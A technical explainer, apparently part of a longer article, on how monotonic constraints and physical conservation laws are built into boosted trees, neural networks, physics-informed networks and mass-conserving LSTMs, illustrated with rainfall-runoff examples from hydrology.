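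If the model is also given the type of ground, a split between rock and sand divides the six storms in the same way as a split at 50 mm of rain, so both have the same gain, 126.75. An unconstrained tree could use either split, and might well learn that heavy rain lowers runoff. The rising rule contains no information about ground, but it forbids the split at 50 mm, so the tree splits on ground, which is the correct explanation. Within each type of ground, runoff rises with rain, so later splits on rain also satisfy the rule.

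### How the effect moves to other inputs

The tree's explanation was right because the other input, ground type, was the real cause. Suppose the model has latitude instead of ground type, and all the rocky catchments happen to be in the north. A split on latitude again has a gain of 126.75, and the rule permits it. The model then uses latitude to account for the difference between rock and sand, so its prediction for a sandy catchment in the north will be badly wrong. Latitude is a proxy input here, meaning an unconstrained input that carries much of the information in a constrained one.

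A proxy can even cancel the effect of a rule. In *Monotone models*, a discussion that the user Garve opened on the GitHub page of InterpretML, a library for interpretable models, the developer Rich Caruana imagines a dataset with two copies of the same input and a rule on only one. Say that the true response falls by 1 for each unit of $x$, and the modeler wrongly requires it to rise with the first copy, $x_1$. The model can fit

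$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - 2x_2$$

This rises with $x_1$ when $x_2$ stays fixed, so it satisfies the rule. But the two copies are always equal in real cases, so the prediction falls by 1 per unit, just as it would without the rule. Caruana points out that this problem doesn't require exact copies, that complex datasets almost always contain many correlated inputs, and that it affects all learning methods.

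For this reason, InterpretML's developers generally recommend imposing the rule on an *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* after training. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus terms for some pairs of inputs. Its `monotonize` function replaces one curve with a nearby monotonic one and leaves the others unchanged, so they can't offset the change. The function also leaves the pair terms unchanged, so a modeler who needs the rule to hold everywhere must leave out any pair that includes the constrained input.

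Several users disagreed. Garve objected that a correction after training only alters the model's output, and preferred to apply constraints during training and let users handle correlated inputs themselves. Another user wanted constraints on all inputs because of financial regulation, and Caruana agreed that constraints during training are the best way to do that. When the developers later added the option, they still advised against it in most cases, except when the modeler is certain of the underlying relationship, as in a physical system. That exception covers many of the rules hydrologists want, though a model can still misuse latitude even when the modeler is certain about the effect of rain.

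It's hard to tell from a finished model how much of an effect has moved to other features. In the YDF example, the rules reduced the number of splits on age from 850 to 384 and on working hours from 539 to 283. Splits on the survey weight, the number of people each record represents, rose from 920 to 1,283. Part of that rise came from the constrained model having more trees (187 against 166), but the number of survey-weight splits per tree also rose, from 5.5 to 6.9.

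The constrained model relies on age and working hours at least as much as the unconstrained one, although the split counts make it look as if some of their effect moved to the survey weight, which is irrelevant. YDF also measures how much accuracy falls when the values of one input are shuffled among the test cases. Shuffling age lowers accuracy by 1.7 percentage points with the rules and 1.6 without, and shuffling working hours lowers it by 0.7 points with the rules and 0.3 without. Shuffling the survey weight lowers it by about 0.1 points either way. The constrained model probably needs fewer splits on age and hours because it has fewer ups and downs to reproduce.

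### Beyond the last split

No choice of bounds changes what happens outside the training data. A tree can place thresholds only between values that occur in training. Once rainfall exceeds the highest threshold, every question about rain has the same answer, so more rain leads to the same leaf in every tree. If $t$ is the highest rain threshold in the whole model, then

$$f(a, z) = f(b, z) \quad \text{for all } a, b > t$$

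and the sum is as flat as the individual trees. For instance, suppose a single tree splits the six storms by ground first and then by rain, until each storm has its own leaf. On sand, the largest storm brought 80 mm of rain and 12 mm of runoff. For a storm of 150 mm, the tree still predicts 12 mm. If runoff continued to rise by 0.3 mm per millimeter of rain, the answer would be 33 mm.

A storm can also be outside the training data even if its rainfall is within the overall range. For example, the data include storms of 80 mm, but the largest on rock was 40 mm, with 30 mm of runoff. This tree's highest rainfall threshold for rock is 35 mm, so it predicts 30 mm of runoff for an 80 mm storm on rock, although continuing the trend on rock would give 62 mm.

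Both answers satisfy a rising rule, and so would 300 mm. The rule guarantees that predictions never fall as the input rises, even far beyond the data, but they don't rise there either, because a tree predicts a constant value beyond its last split. A flood model with this flaw would pass any test of direction and still greatly underestimate the worst floods.

LightGBM can fit a straight line in each leaf instead of a constant, so the prediction can keep changing beyond the last threshold. But it enforces monotonic rules only when choosing the splits, not when fitting the lines, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed to move in the required direction. A line fitted to a few noisy storms may slope downward, and the prediction can then keep falling beyond the data.

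Another way is to have the trees predict runoff as a share of rainfall. On rock, this share was 0.70, 0.73 and 0.75 for the three storms. If the trees predict the share under a rising rule and the modeler multiplies it by the rainfall, an 80 mm storm gives 0.75 × 80 = 60 mm of runoff. Predicted runoff now keeps rising with rain, although the share predicted by the trees is still flat beyond the data. The extra 30 mm comes from the modeler's assumption that larger storms lose about the same share of their water, which the modeler has to justify from knowledge of the catchment.

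## How neural networks are made monotonic

Neural networks have no splits to reject, so monotonic rules must be enforced in other ways, and networks rarely learn such rules perfectly from data. In *Learning to Bound* (2026), networks estimate an upper bound on a probability that should never rise as more facts become known. An unconstrained network broke this rule on 28.6% of the tested pairs, while a network built to be monotonic broke it on none.

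### Non-negative weights

The oldest method, according to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), dates from 1993, when Norman Archer and Shouhong Wang restricted the signs of a network's weights. Each unit in a network computes

$$h = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

where $b$ is an adjustable constant and $\sigma$ is the activation function, the unit's fixed nonlinear function. If $w_1$ isn't negative, raising $x_1$ can't lower the sum, and if $\sigma$ never falls, $h$ can't fall either. The next layer then receives numbers that have risen or stayed the same, so the same argument applies there, and so on up to the prediction. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives the full proof in a few lines. The proof assumes nothing about the data, so the rule holds for every possible input.

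To keep a weight from going negative during training, the software stores an unrestricted number $v$ and uses $|v|$, $v^2$ or $e^v$ as the weight. If the output must fall as an input rises, the modeler flips the sign of that input. An input with no monotonic rule can have first-layer weights of either sign, as long as all later weights are non-negative.

The difficulty is the activation function, which in many modern networks is ReLU, $\max(0, z)$. It is zero for negative sums and a straight line with slope 1 for positive ones. ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that combining rising convex functions with non-negative weights only gives more convex functions, so the prediction can rise ever faster with an input but can't level off.

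Many real responses level off. Suppose a field loses 0, 8 and 10 mm of water a week to evaporation when its soil moisture is 0%, 10% and 20%. A ReLU network with non-negative weights is a convex function, so its middle prediction can't exceed the average of the outer two. It must therefore be wrong by at least 1.5 mm at one or more of these points, however large the network is.

*On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that these networks also can't approximate some convex functions, such as the larger of two inputs, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. In such a network, the effect of one input can't shrink as another input rises, but the effect of $x_1$ on the maximum drops from 1 to 0 once $x_2$ exceeds it. For the same reason, the network couldn't learn that irrigation matters less after heavy rain.

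S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid, which level off at both ends, avoid these limits but make training harder. Non-negative weights all push a sum in the same direction. For example, if a unit has 100 inputs of 0.5 and each weight is 0.1, the sum is 5. The sigmoid's slope there is about 0.007, compared with 0.25 at its center. Training adjusts weights in proportion to this slope, so a network that starts like this learns very slowly.

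### Minimums, maximums and grids

In 1998 Joseph Sill found a way to bend the function in both directions. His network computes many straight lines with positive slopes, takes the largest value within each group of lines, and then takes the smallest of those results. Neither step can break a rising rule. Two lines are enough for the evaporation example:

$$f(x) = \min(0.8x,\; 6 + 0.2x)$$

This gives exactly 0, 8 and 10 mm.

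Only one line determines the prediction at any point, so a training example adjusts only that line, and some lines may never be used. Christian Igel's smooth version from 2024 lets every line contribute a little, but this makes some calculations harder. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) includes a simple formula for the input at which Sill's network reaches a target value, but the smooth version has no such formula. The newest variant, in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), passes each group's maximum through a small monotonic network before taking the minimum.

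Lattice networks start from a table instead. The modeler places a grid over the inputs, and the network learns a value at each grid point and interpolates between them. Here is a grid for predicting runoff in millimeters, with two levels of each input:

| | No rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Dry soil | 0 | 10 |
| Wet soil | 2 | 40 |

The prediction at the center of this grid is 13 mm, the average of the four values. For runoff to rise with rain, each row must increase from left to right. These two inequalities guarantee the rule everywhere on the grid, because the effect of rain at any soil moisture is a weighted average of its effects in the two rows.

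The drawback is size, since even with only two levels per input, 20 inputs need $2^{20}$ grid values, more than a million. Deep lattice networks instead combine many small grids, each covering a few inputs. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), companies have used lattice methods in production ranking systems. Deep lattice networks can still be slow to train. In *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019), Gupta, Shukla and colleagues trained one on airline sales data. Using five inputs per grid instead of three raised the training time from about 12 minutes to more than two hours without improving the predictions.

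### Activations that bend both ways

Davor Runje and Sharath Shankaranarayana returned to non-negative weights in 2023 and changed the activations. Some units in each layer use a convex function such as ReLU, some use its mirror image $-\sigma(-z)$, and some use an S-shaped combination of the two. The mirror image of ReLU is $\min(0, z)$, which rises and then goes flat. With one unit of each of the first two kinds, the evaporation curve becomes

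$$f(x) = 8 + 0.8\min(0,\, x-10) + 0.2\max(0,\, x-10)$$

All the weights are positive, and the slope drops from 0.8 to 0.2. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) also uses this design to make a material's internal energy rise with entropy and fall with volume.

Sartor and colleagues later proved that the S-shaped units are unnecessary. Four layers with non-negative weights can approximate any monotonic function if the activations alternate between ReLU and its mirror image. The earlier guarantee for Runje and Shankaranarayana's design needed more layers as the number of inputs grew. Like most results of this kind, the proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

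Sartor and colleagues also removed the restriction on the weights. Their layer multiplies positive weights by $\sigma(x)$ and negative weights by $\sigma(-x)$:

$$\hat f(x) = W^+\sigma(x) + W^-\sigma(-x) + b$$

Since $\sigma(-x)$ decreases as $x$ increases, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a function that increases with $x$. Training can therefore switch a connection from one shape to the other by changing the sign of its weight. The usual starting values for weights also work, which removes much of the difficulty with initialization.

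In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) tested Runje and Shankaranarayana's design on 100 noisy points from a curve that rises overall but dips slightly in the middle. They trained each model 100 times and checked the slope at 10,000 points. The monotonic network satisfied the rule in all 100 runs, but a network with a penalty for violations satisfied it in only two. Wiedemann and colleagues' own method also satisfied the rule every time but fitted the data less closely, with an average error of 0.096 against 0.085.

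### The Lipschitz method

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, allow negative weights but limit how steep the network can be. A function with such a limit is called Lipschitz. They train a network $g$ whose slope with respect to each input always stays between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and then add a straight line for each input in the set $S$ that should have a rising effect:

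$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda\sum_{i \in S} x_i$$

The added term raises the slope by $\lambda$, so the slope of $f$ with respect to each of these inputs lies between 0 and $2\lambda$.

In the earlier example of storms on rock and sand, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the added term has a slope of 0.5, so $g$ needs a slope of 0.3 to match the slope of 0.8 on rock, and −0.2 to match the slope of 0.3 on sand. When $g$ falls as steeply as it can, $f$ is flat. When $g$ rises as steeply as it can, $f$ rises by 1 mm per millimeter of rain, which is a sensible ceiling for runoff. The method therefore limits the size of the response as well as its direction.

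The modeler has to choose $\lambda$ and the units of the inputs carefully, because the limit on $g$ also applies to inputs without a rule. If sand is coded as 0 and rock as 1, changing the ground from sand to rock can change the prediction by at most 0.5 mm. But for a 60 mm storm, continuing the trend on rock gives 40 mm more runoff than on sand. Coding rock as 100 would allow a difference of up to 50 mm.

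To limit the slope, the software scales down each layer's weights when the sum of their absolute values is too large. It has to limit the slope for each input separately. If it limited only the combined (Euclidean) length of the slopes to 0.5, $g$ couldn't have a slope of −0.5 in two inputs at once, so $f$ could never be flat in both. ReLU's flat half also loses some of the slope at each layer, so Nolte and colleagues replace ReLU with an operation that preserves the slope by sorting small groups of numbers.

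The monotonic Lipschitz network was developed for LHCb, a particle physics experiment at CERN, which uses it to decide in real time which collisions to record. The physicists wanted the model to give higher scores to particles that travel farther before decaying, but an unconstrained network rejected some of the farthest-traveling ones. Monotonic boosted trees fixed this but produced a jagged boundary between what to keep and what to discard, which can complicate later analysis. The Lipschitz network's boundary was smooth. Both monotonic models kept a few percent fewer of the wanted decays overall, but the physicists accepted this loss because the models treated short-lived and long-lived particles more evenly.

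### Searching for violations and repairing them

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with an ordinary ReLU network. Like Kumar's check on trees, their method uses a solver to find pairs of inputs that break the monotonic rule, looking for the worst violations involving each training example. In regression tasks, the method gives all the points involved their average prediction as a new target, retrains the network on them and repeats. This removed an average of 62% of the violations in test data, so retraining alone doesn't guarantee that the network is monotonic.

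The guarantee comes from a second step at prediction time. Suppose the network predicts 14 mm of runoff for 30 mm of rain but only 12 mm for 40 mm. When someone asks for a prediction at 40 mm, the solver searches all smaller amounts of rain, with the other inputs fixed, and returns the highest prediction it finds:

$$f^u(x) = \max_{L \le x' \le x} f(x')$$

If the search finds nothing higher than 14 mm, the output at 40 mm is 14 mm. This "upper envelope" never decreases. The guarantee holds only within the search range, which starts at $L$ and which the modeler chooses.

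The network keeps its full flexibility during training, but each prediction then requires extra computation and takes up to a few seconds, or longer for larger networks. That may be fine for a loan application, but at three seconds each, predictions for 10,000 catchments would take over eight hours on one machine. Searching the whole network for its worst violation is slower still and took 48 minutes in one test.

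The method can also improve accuracy. On a dataset of Boston house prices, with a rule that prices fall as crime rises, the mean squared error dropped from 14.4 for the original network to 11.1 with both steps.

All these methods take a fixed list of inputs, not a time series. Non-negative weights alone don't make an LSTM monotonic, because the LSTM multiplies its memory by other internal numbers, and when the memory is negative, a larger multiplier gives a lower result. This is a serious gap for hydrology, where the LSTM is the leading network. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* proposes a monotonic network that has a memory.

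### Outside the training data

The earlier tree predicted 12 mm of runoff on sand for both an 80 mm storm and a 150 mm storm. Many monotonic networks can predict more runoff for the larger storm, though how much more depends on the network's design.

The output of a network with sigmoid units has a ceiling because each unit's output does, and it approaches that ceiling gradually instead of stopping at a threshold. A lattice has an edge, and if the modeler treats larger inputs as if they were on that edge, the prediction stays constant beyond it, as a tree's does. Sill's network and the networks of Sartor and colleagues eventually follow a straight line as the input grows. If the line for sand keeps its slope of 0.3, the prediction for the 150 mm storm is 33 mm. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the Lipschitz network could predict anything from 12 mm to 82 mm, since each of the extra 70 mm of rain adds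 between 0 and 1 mm.

Nolte and colleagues show the benefit of monotonic networks by fitting noisy data from a rising curve. Beyond the range of the data, their unconstrained networks rose or fell depending on the noise near the edge, while the monotonic ones never fell. How fast the monotonic networks rise there is still an assumption that comes from their design rather than from anything known about storms.

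### Standing on shared benchmarks

Researchers compare these networks on a handful of public datasets. COMPAS contains about 6,000 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Auto MPG contains about 400 cars, and the task is to predict fuel economy, which should fall with weight, engine size and horsepower. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model*, ran most of the designs themselves, ten times each. Their results differ from the ones Sartor and colleagues list:

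| Design | COMPAS accuracy (Sartor and colleagues) | COMPAS accuracy (Tang and colleagues) | Auto MPG squared error (Sartor and colleagues) | Auto MPG squared error (Tang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | 69.3% | 69.2% | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Sill's min-max network | 67.8% | 69.8% | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2% | 69.2% | 8.4 | 10.8 |

For Auto MPG, the last column shows the squares of the root-mean-square errors that Tang and colleagues report. Sill's network is the worst of the three on COMPAS in one paper and the best in the other. Plain non-negative weights likewise rank last on Auto MPG in one paper and first in the other. Differences in tuning and data preparation probably matter at least as much as the choice of design.

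Sartor and colleagues' own network has the best or joint best score on all five of their datasets, but its lead on COMPAS is only 0.2 percentage points. These datasets may be too easy to reveal differences between the designs. Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% on COMPAS with a network of 37 parameters, while an earlier monotonic network with 23,112 parameters reached 68.8%.

Tang and colleagues scored best or joint best on five of six datasets with a version of their model that doesn't strictly enforce monotonicity. They think this is because real relationships aren't always monotonic. For instance, body mass index is correlated with diabetes but doesn't necessarily cause it.

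### Monotonic Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

The newest design on these benchmarks is a monotonic version of the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN. An ordinary network learns a weight for each connection, but a KAN learns a whole curve, which people can plot and inspect. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, build each curve from overlapping smooth bumps. The curve rises if the heights of successive bumps increase, so they compute each height by adding a positive number to the one before:

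$$\gamma_k = \gamma_{k-1} + e^{\omega_k}$$

Training can set $\omega_k$ to any value without breaking the rule. The weights that scale the curves are also exponentials, so they are always positive. The curves are limited to a fixed range of inputs, which doesn't adapt to the data.

The monotonic KAN scored 69.6% on COMPAS, against 69.5% for Igel's smooth min-max network. Enforcing monotonicity made a much bigger difference in learning increasing polynomials with six inputs, where an ordinary KAN had a median squared error of 16,063, compared with 0.05 for the monotonic KAN and 0.02 for the smooth min-max network.

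Krasnov and colleagues also ran a test more directly relevant to whether models are right for the right reasons. They generated small images of a bright spot by varying three known factors, its width, height and brightness. Increasing any factor makes every pixel brighter or leaves it unchanged. Each network had to compress an image into three numbers and reconstruct it, without being told the factors. They scored how well the sum of the three learned numbers ranked the images by the sum of the true factors, with 100 as a perfect score. They also scored how well each learned number captured a single factor.

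| Network | Rank agreement | One factor per number | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40.1 | 27.6 | 3.7 |
| Ordinary KAN | 49.4 | 10.1 | 5.8 |
| Smooth min-max | 80.1 | 68.0 | 37.0 |
| Monotonic KAN | 83.0 | 72.6 | 12.1 |

The networks that were best at reconstructing the images were the least accurate at recovering the factors. Most of the improvement in recovering the factors seems to come from the monotonic rule, since the smooth min-max network, which is also monotonic, recovered them nearly as well as the monotonic KAN.

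However, part of this result follows from the design. Every pixel rises with every factor, and a monotonic network's learned numbers rise with every pixel, so those numbers must also rise with every factor. An ordinary network that encoded brightness perfectly but in reverse could get a poor rank score. Unless someone rescales the factors, the rank score also barely reflects width and height. They run from 1 to 10 while brightness runs from 1 to 100, so brightness accounts for about 98% of the variance in the sum. The score for one factor per number is better evidence, and it also favors the monotonic networks.

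Krasnov and colleagues also proved that if an unconstrained network sorts data into round clusters using $N$ learned numbers, some monotonic function can produce the same clusters with at most $2N$. They split a number that both rises and falls into a rising part and a falling part, and store the falling part with its sign reversed. As with the four-layer result, this doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function.

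### Monotonicity inside language models

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, use non-negative weights to make a small language model more robust. They constrain the layers that process each word's internal representation separately, but not the layers that combine information across words, so the model as a whole isn't monotonic. The constrained model was much harder to disrupt with deliberately misleading input, and its summaries were only slightly worse. The constraint acts on the model's internal numbers, so unlike a rule about rain and runoff, it encodes no knowledge about the world.

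## How physical laws are built into neural networks

A physical law, unlike a monotonic rule, is usually an equation that links several quantities exactly. In the water balance of a catchment, for example, rain equals evaporation plus runoff plus the change in storage. A modeler can penalize a network for breaking the equation, design the network so that it cannot do so, or keep an existing physical model and use the network only for the parts that are hard to write down.

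### Penalties for breaking an equation

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced the physics-informed neural network. It takes a place $x$ and a time $t$ and predicts a quantity $u$, such as the speed of a fluid. The software that trains the network can also compute how fast $u$ changes in space and time. Putting those rates into the physical equation shows how far its two sides are from balancing, a difference called the residual, $f$. The loss then has two parts:

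$$L = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\big(u(t_i,x_i)-u_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_f} f(t_j,x_j)^2$$

The first part is the error at $N_u$ points where the answer is known. The second is the average squared residual at $N_f$ collocation points, which are places and times where the modeler checks the equation. Collocation points need no measurements, so there can be thousands of them. The number $\lambda$ sets how much a violation of the equation counts. Raissi and colleagues added the two parts without weighting them, which amounts to $\lambda = 1$.

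Raissi and colleagues tried this on Burgers' equation, a simplified equation of fluid flow in which a smooth wave steepens into a sharp front. With 100 known values at the starting time and the boundaries, and 10,000 collocation points, the error was 0.07% of the size of the solution. But the error changed erratically with the number of collocation points, and with the same 100 known values it was 6.6% for 2,000 points and 27% for 4,000. They acknowledged that nothing guarantees that training will find the best solution.

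### Why training stalls

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, showed how badly this can go on an easy problem. In their convection equation, a pattern moves sideways at speed $\beta$ without changing shape:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0$$

If the pattern starts as $\sin(x)$, the exact answer is $\sin(x - \beta t)$. The network learned this for slow speeds but not for fast ones:

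| Speed $\beta$ | Error with ordinary training | Error when training starts at a low speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

A constant prediction also satisfies this equation, because all its rates of change are zero. A network can therefore match the sine wave at the start, flatten out soon afterwards and be penalized only for the short transition. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%, close to the network's error at high speeds. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) describes the same pattern as typical of these failures, with a residual close to zero but a solution far from the true one.

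High speeds also unbalance the loss. An error in the slope $\partial u/\partial x$ is multiplied by $\beta$ and then squared, so at $\beta = 30$ it adds 900 times as much to the penalty as at $\beta = 1$. Krishnapriyan and colleagues mapped the loss around their trained networks and found that it was smooth at low speeds but rugged at high speeds, where training got stuck.

No value of $\lambda$ solved the problem. Lowering it smoothed the loss surface, but the solutions then broke the equation. The network was large enough, since it did well when Krishnapriyan and colleagues first trained it with a low speed in the equation and then raised the speed in steps, as the last column shows. They also tried dividing time into short segments and using the solution at the end of each segment as the starting condition for the next. On a problem that combined a chemical reaction with diffusion, this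 cut the error from 94% to 2.4%.

*Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation* (Otchere and Shields, 2026) describes later methods that reduce interference between the equation and the known values. Some adjust how much each counts during training, and others alter training steps when the two conflict. With both kinds of method, the equation and the known values still compete for the same network weights.

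*Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) attributes part of the trouble to equations with high-order derivatives, which amplify noise early in training. For example, the second derivative of a small ripple in the prediction, $0.01\sin(20x)$, has an amplitude of 4. The paper's remedy, based on constrained optimization, lowered errors by orders of magnitude on several benchmarks. *FP64 is All You Need* argues instead that the failed solution is in the same valley of the loss as the true one and that training stops too early, a problem it links to the precision of the arithmetic. If that is right, simply switching to 64-bit numbers would fix some of these failures.

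In these problems the known values and the equation are both correct, so a perfect solution exists. With real measurements there may be none. Take the earlier mountain catchment, with 800 mm of recorded rain and snow a year but 850 mm of streamflow. If we ignore evaporation, the recorded water balance implies a flow $q$ of 800 mm, and the loss is

$$(q - 850)^2 + \lambda(q-800)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the best prediction is 825 mm, and with $\lambda = 9$ it is 805 mm. Every positive value of $\lambda$ gives a prediction between the measured flow and the flow that would balance the recorded water. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore means deciding how far to trust the rain gauges.

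### No guarantee on new inputs

Even successful training controls the residual only at the collocation points. If the residual happens to be zero at each of those points, it adds nothing to the loss, however large it is between them. Otchere and Shields developed a diagnostic for this problem because a modeler cannot tell from a low residual whether they have used too few points.

The problem is worse for a network that handles new inputs, such as next year's weather, because the penalty shaped its weights during training but isn't applied when it makes a prediction. Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2025), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning*, warn that small violations can build up in long simulations. For instance, a model that wrongly loses 0.1% of its stored water each day would lose 31% in a year without rain. They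 point out that some methods enforce the law strictly during training but not afterwards, and so have the same weakness.

One way to close this gap is to correct each prediction. Suppose 100 mm of rain falls and a network predicts 32 mm of evaporation, 47 mm of runoff and 27 mm of added storage, a total of 106 mm. The closest predictions that add up to 100 mm are 30, 45 and 25 mm. Spotorno and colleagues build a correction like this into their network and apply it at every time step, which takes extra computation. The correction makes the budget balance, but in this example it subtracts 2 mm from each prediction even if only the evaporation was wrong.

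### Output layers that balance exactly

Some laws are easy to build in. If the temperature must be zero at both ends of a rod that runs from $x=0$ to $x=1$, the modeler can multiply the network's output by $x(1-x)$. The product is zero at both ends whatever the network predicts. Otchere and Shields note that this gets difficult when the boundary has a complicated shape.

To enforce conservation laws, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues have the network predict all but a few of the outputs and calculate the rest from the balance (*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, 2019). In the 100 mm storm, the network would predict 32 mm of evaporation and 27 mm of added storage, and a fixed final layer would calculate the runoff as 100 − 32 − 27 = 41 mm. They include this layer during training, so the network also learns from errors in the calculated output.

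One method of building physical laws into a neural network was developed for a network that represents clouds and convection in a climate model. The network's final layers enforced four balances (energy, water and two kinds of radiation) to within rounding error. Even a small error in the energy balance matters in a climate model because, over a long simulation, the spurious energy could exceed the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap.

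When a balance holds exactly, the errors in its terms must cancel. If the true values for the storm were 30 mm of evaporation, 25 mm of storage and 45 mm of runoff, the first two predictions would each be 2 mm too high, so the calculated runoff would be 4 mm too low. Beucler and colleagues found larger errors in the calculated outputs, which they could reduce by giving those outputs more weight in the loss. Predictions can also balance exactly and still be physically impossible. If the network predicts 60 mm of evaporation and 50 mm of storage, the calculated runoff is −10 mm.

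### The mass-conserving LSTM

An output layer can balance only what the network predicts, and most streamflow networks predict flow alone. The rest of the water may stay in the catchment as snow or groundwater for months, so the network's memory has to keep track of it. An ordinary LSTM stores its memory as a list of numbers in cells and can add any amount to them at each step. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, turned those cells into stores of water. Each day, the network updates them as follows:

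$$m^t = R^t c^{t-1} + i^t x^t$$
$$c^t = (1-o^t)\odot m^t$$
$$h^t = o^t \odot m^t$$

Here $c^{t-1}$ lists the water left in each cell from the day before, and $x^t$ is the day's rain and snow. The input gate $i^t$ divides that new water among the cells in shares that add up to one. The matrix $R^t$ moves stored water between cells. Each column gives the shares of one cell's water that go to each cell, including the share it keeps, so each column also adds up to one. The output gate $o^t$ gives the fraction of water each cell releases, and $\odot$ means multiplying cell by cell.

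The network learns how to set the gates from the weather, the catchment's characteristics and the current distribution of water. The output gate, for example, is

$$o^t = \sigma\!\left(W a^t + U\frac{c^{t-1}}{\sum_k c_k^{t-1}} + V x^t + b\right)$$

where $a^t$ contains temperature, solar radiation, humidity and 27 fixed features of the catchment. $W$, $U$, $V$ and $b$ are adjustable weights, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps each fraction between 0 and 1.

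Here is an example of one day with 20 mm of rain and three cells. In the streamflow version, the predicted flow excludes water that leaves one of the cells, which Hoedt and colleagues call a trash cell, to allow for evaporation and other losses. The names of the other two cells are only illustrative, because a real network's cells have no labels.

| Water (mm) | Trash cell | Soil | Groundwater | Total |
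|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored the day before | 0 | 40 | 92 | 132 |
| After moving water between cells | 2 | 34 | 96 | 132 |
| Share of the rain | 2 | 14 | 4 | 20 |
| Total before release | 4 | 48 | 100 | 152 |
| Released | 2 | 12 | 5 | 19 |
| Left in store | 2 | 36 | 95 | 133 |

The matrix sends 5% of the soil water to the trash cell and 10% to groundwater, and leaves the rest in place. The input gate sends 10% of the rain to the trash cell, 70% to the soil and 20% to groundwater. The output gate then releases half the water in the trash cell, a quarter of the soil water and 5% of the groundwater. The predicted flow is 17 mm, made up of 12 mm from the soil and 5 mm from groundwater. The 2 mm released from the trash cell leaves the model without being counted as flow.

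The total would balance with any other gates too. Since each column of $R^t$ adds up to one, moving water between cells cannot change the amount in store, and since the input shares add up to one, the new water adds exactly $x^t$. The last two equations only split the result into what stays and what leaves. Summing over the cells $k$ gives

$$\sum_k c^t_k + \sum_k h^t_k = \sum_k c^{t-1}_k + x^t$$

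for any weights and any weather, including weather unlike anything in the training data.

Hoedt and colleagues made several choices to suit hydrology. At the start of training, each cell releases only about 5% of its water a day, so that the network begins with a long memory. They also calculate the shares in $R^t$ with a function that can give exactly zero, which worked better than one that always moves a little water between every pair of cells. They suggest this is because some transfers never happen in nature, such as groundwater turning directly into snow. The matrix takes a lot of computation, however, because with 64 cells it has 4,096 entries, which the network recalculates for each day it simulates.

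Letting the network rescale the recorded rain to correct for measurement errors made the predictions worse, so the final version does not do this. It can discard surplus water but cannot add any, so it cannot correct for gauges that miss snow.

### Hybrid models

The mass-conserving LSTM has to work out for itself what its cells represent. A hybrid model starts from stores that hydrologists have already named. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*, used HBV, a simple catchment model with five stores: the snowpack, liquid water held in the snow, soil water, and an upper and a lower groundwater zone. Fixed equations move water between them. One gives the amount of rain and snowmelt that goes toward runoff instead of staying in the soil:

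$$P_{\text{eff}} = \min\!\left(\left(\frac{S}{S_{\max}}\right)^{\beta},\, 1\right)\times(\text{rain} + \text{melt})$$

$S$ is the water in the soil, $S_{\max}$ is the most it can hold against gravity, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the speed in the convection equation) controls how strongly runoff depends on wetness. When the soil is half full and 20 mm of rain falls, 10 mm goes toward runoff if $\beta = 1$ and 5 mm if $\beta = 2$.

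Hydrologists traditionally adjust such parameters for each catchment until the model matches the measured flow. In the hybrid, an LSTM takes the weather and the catchment's soils, slopes and vegetation as inputs and predicts the parameters. Nobody can measure $\beta$ directly, so there are no correct values to train on. Instead, the software runs HBV with the predicted parameters, compares the resulting flow with the measured flow, and traces the error back through HBV's equations to the LSTM's weights. One LSTM serves every catchment, so it can also estimate parameters for a river without a gauge.

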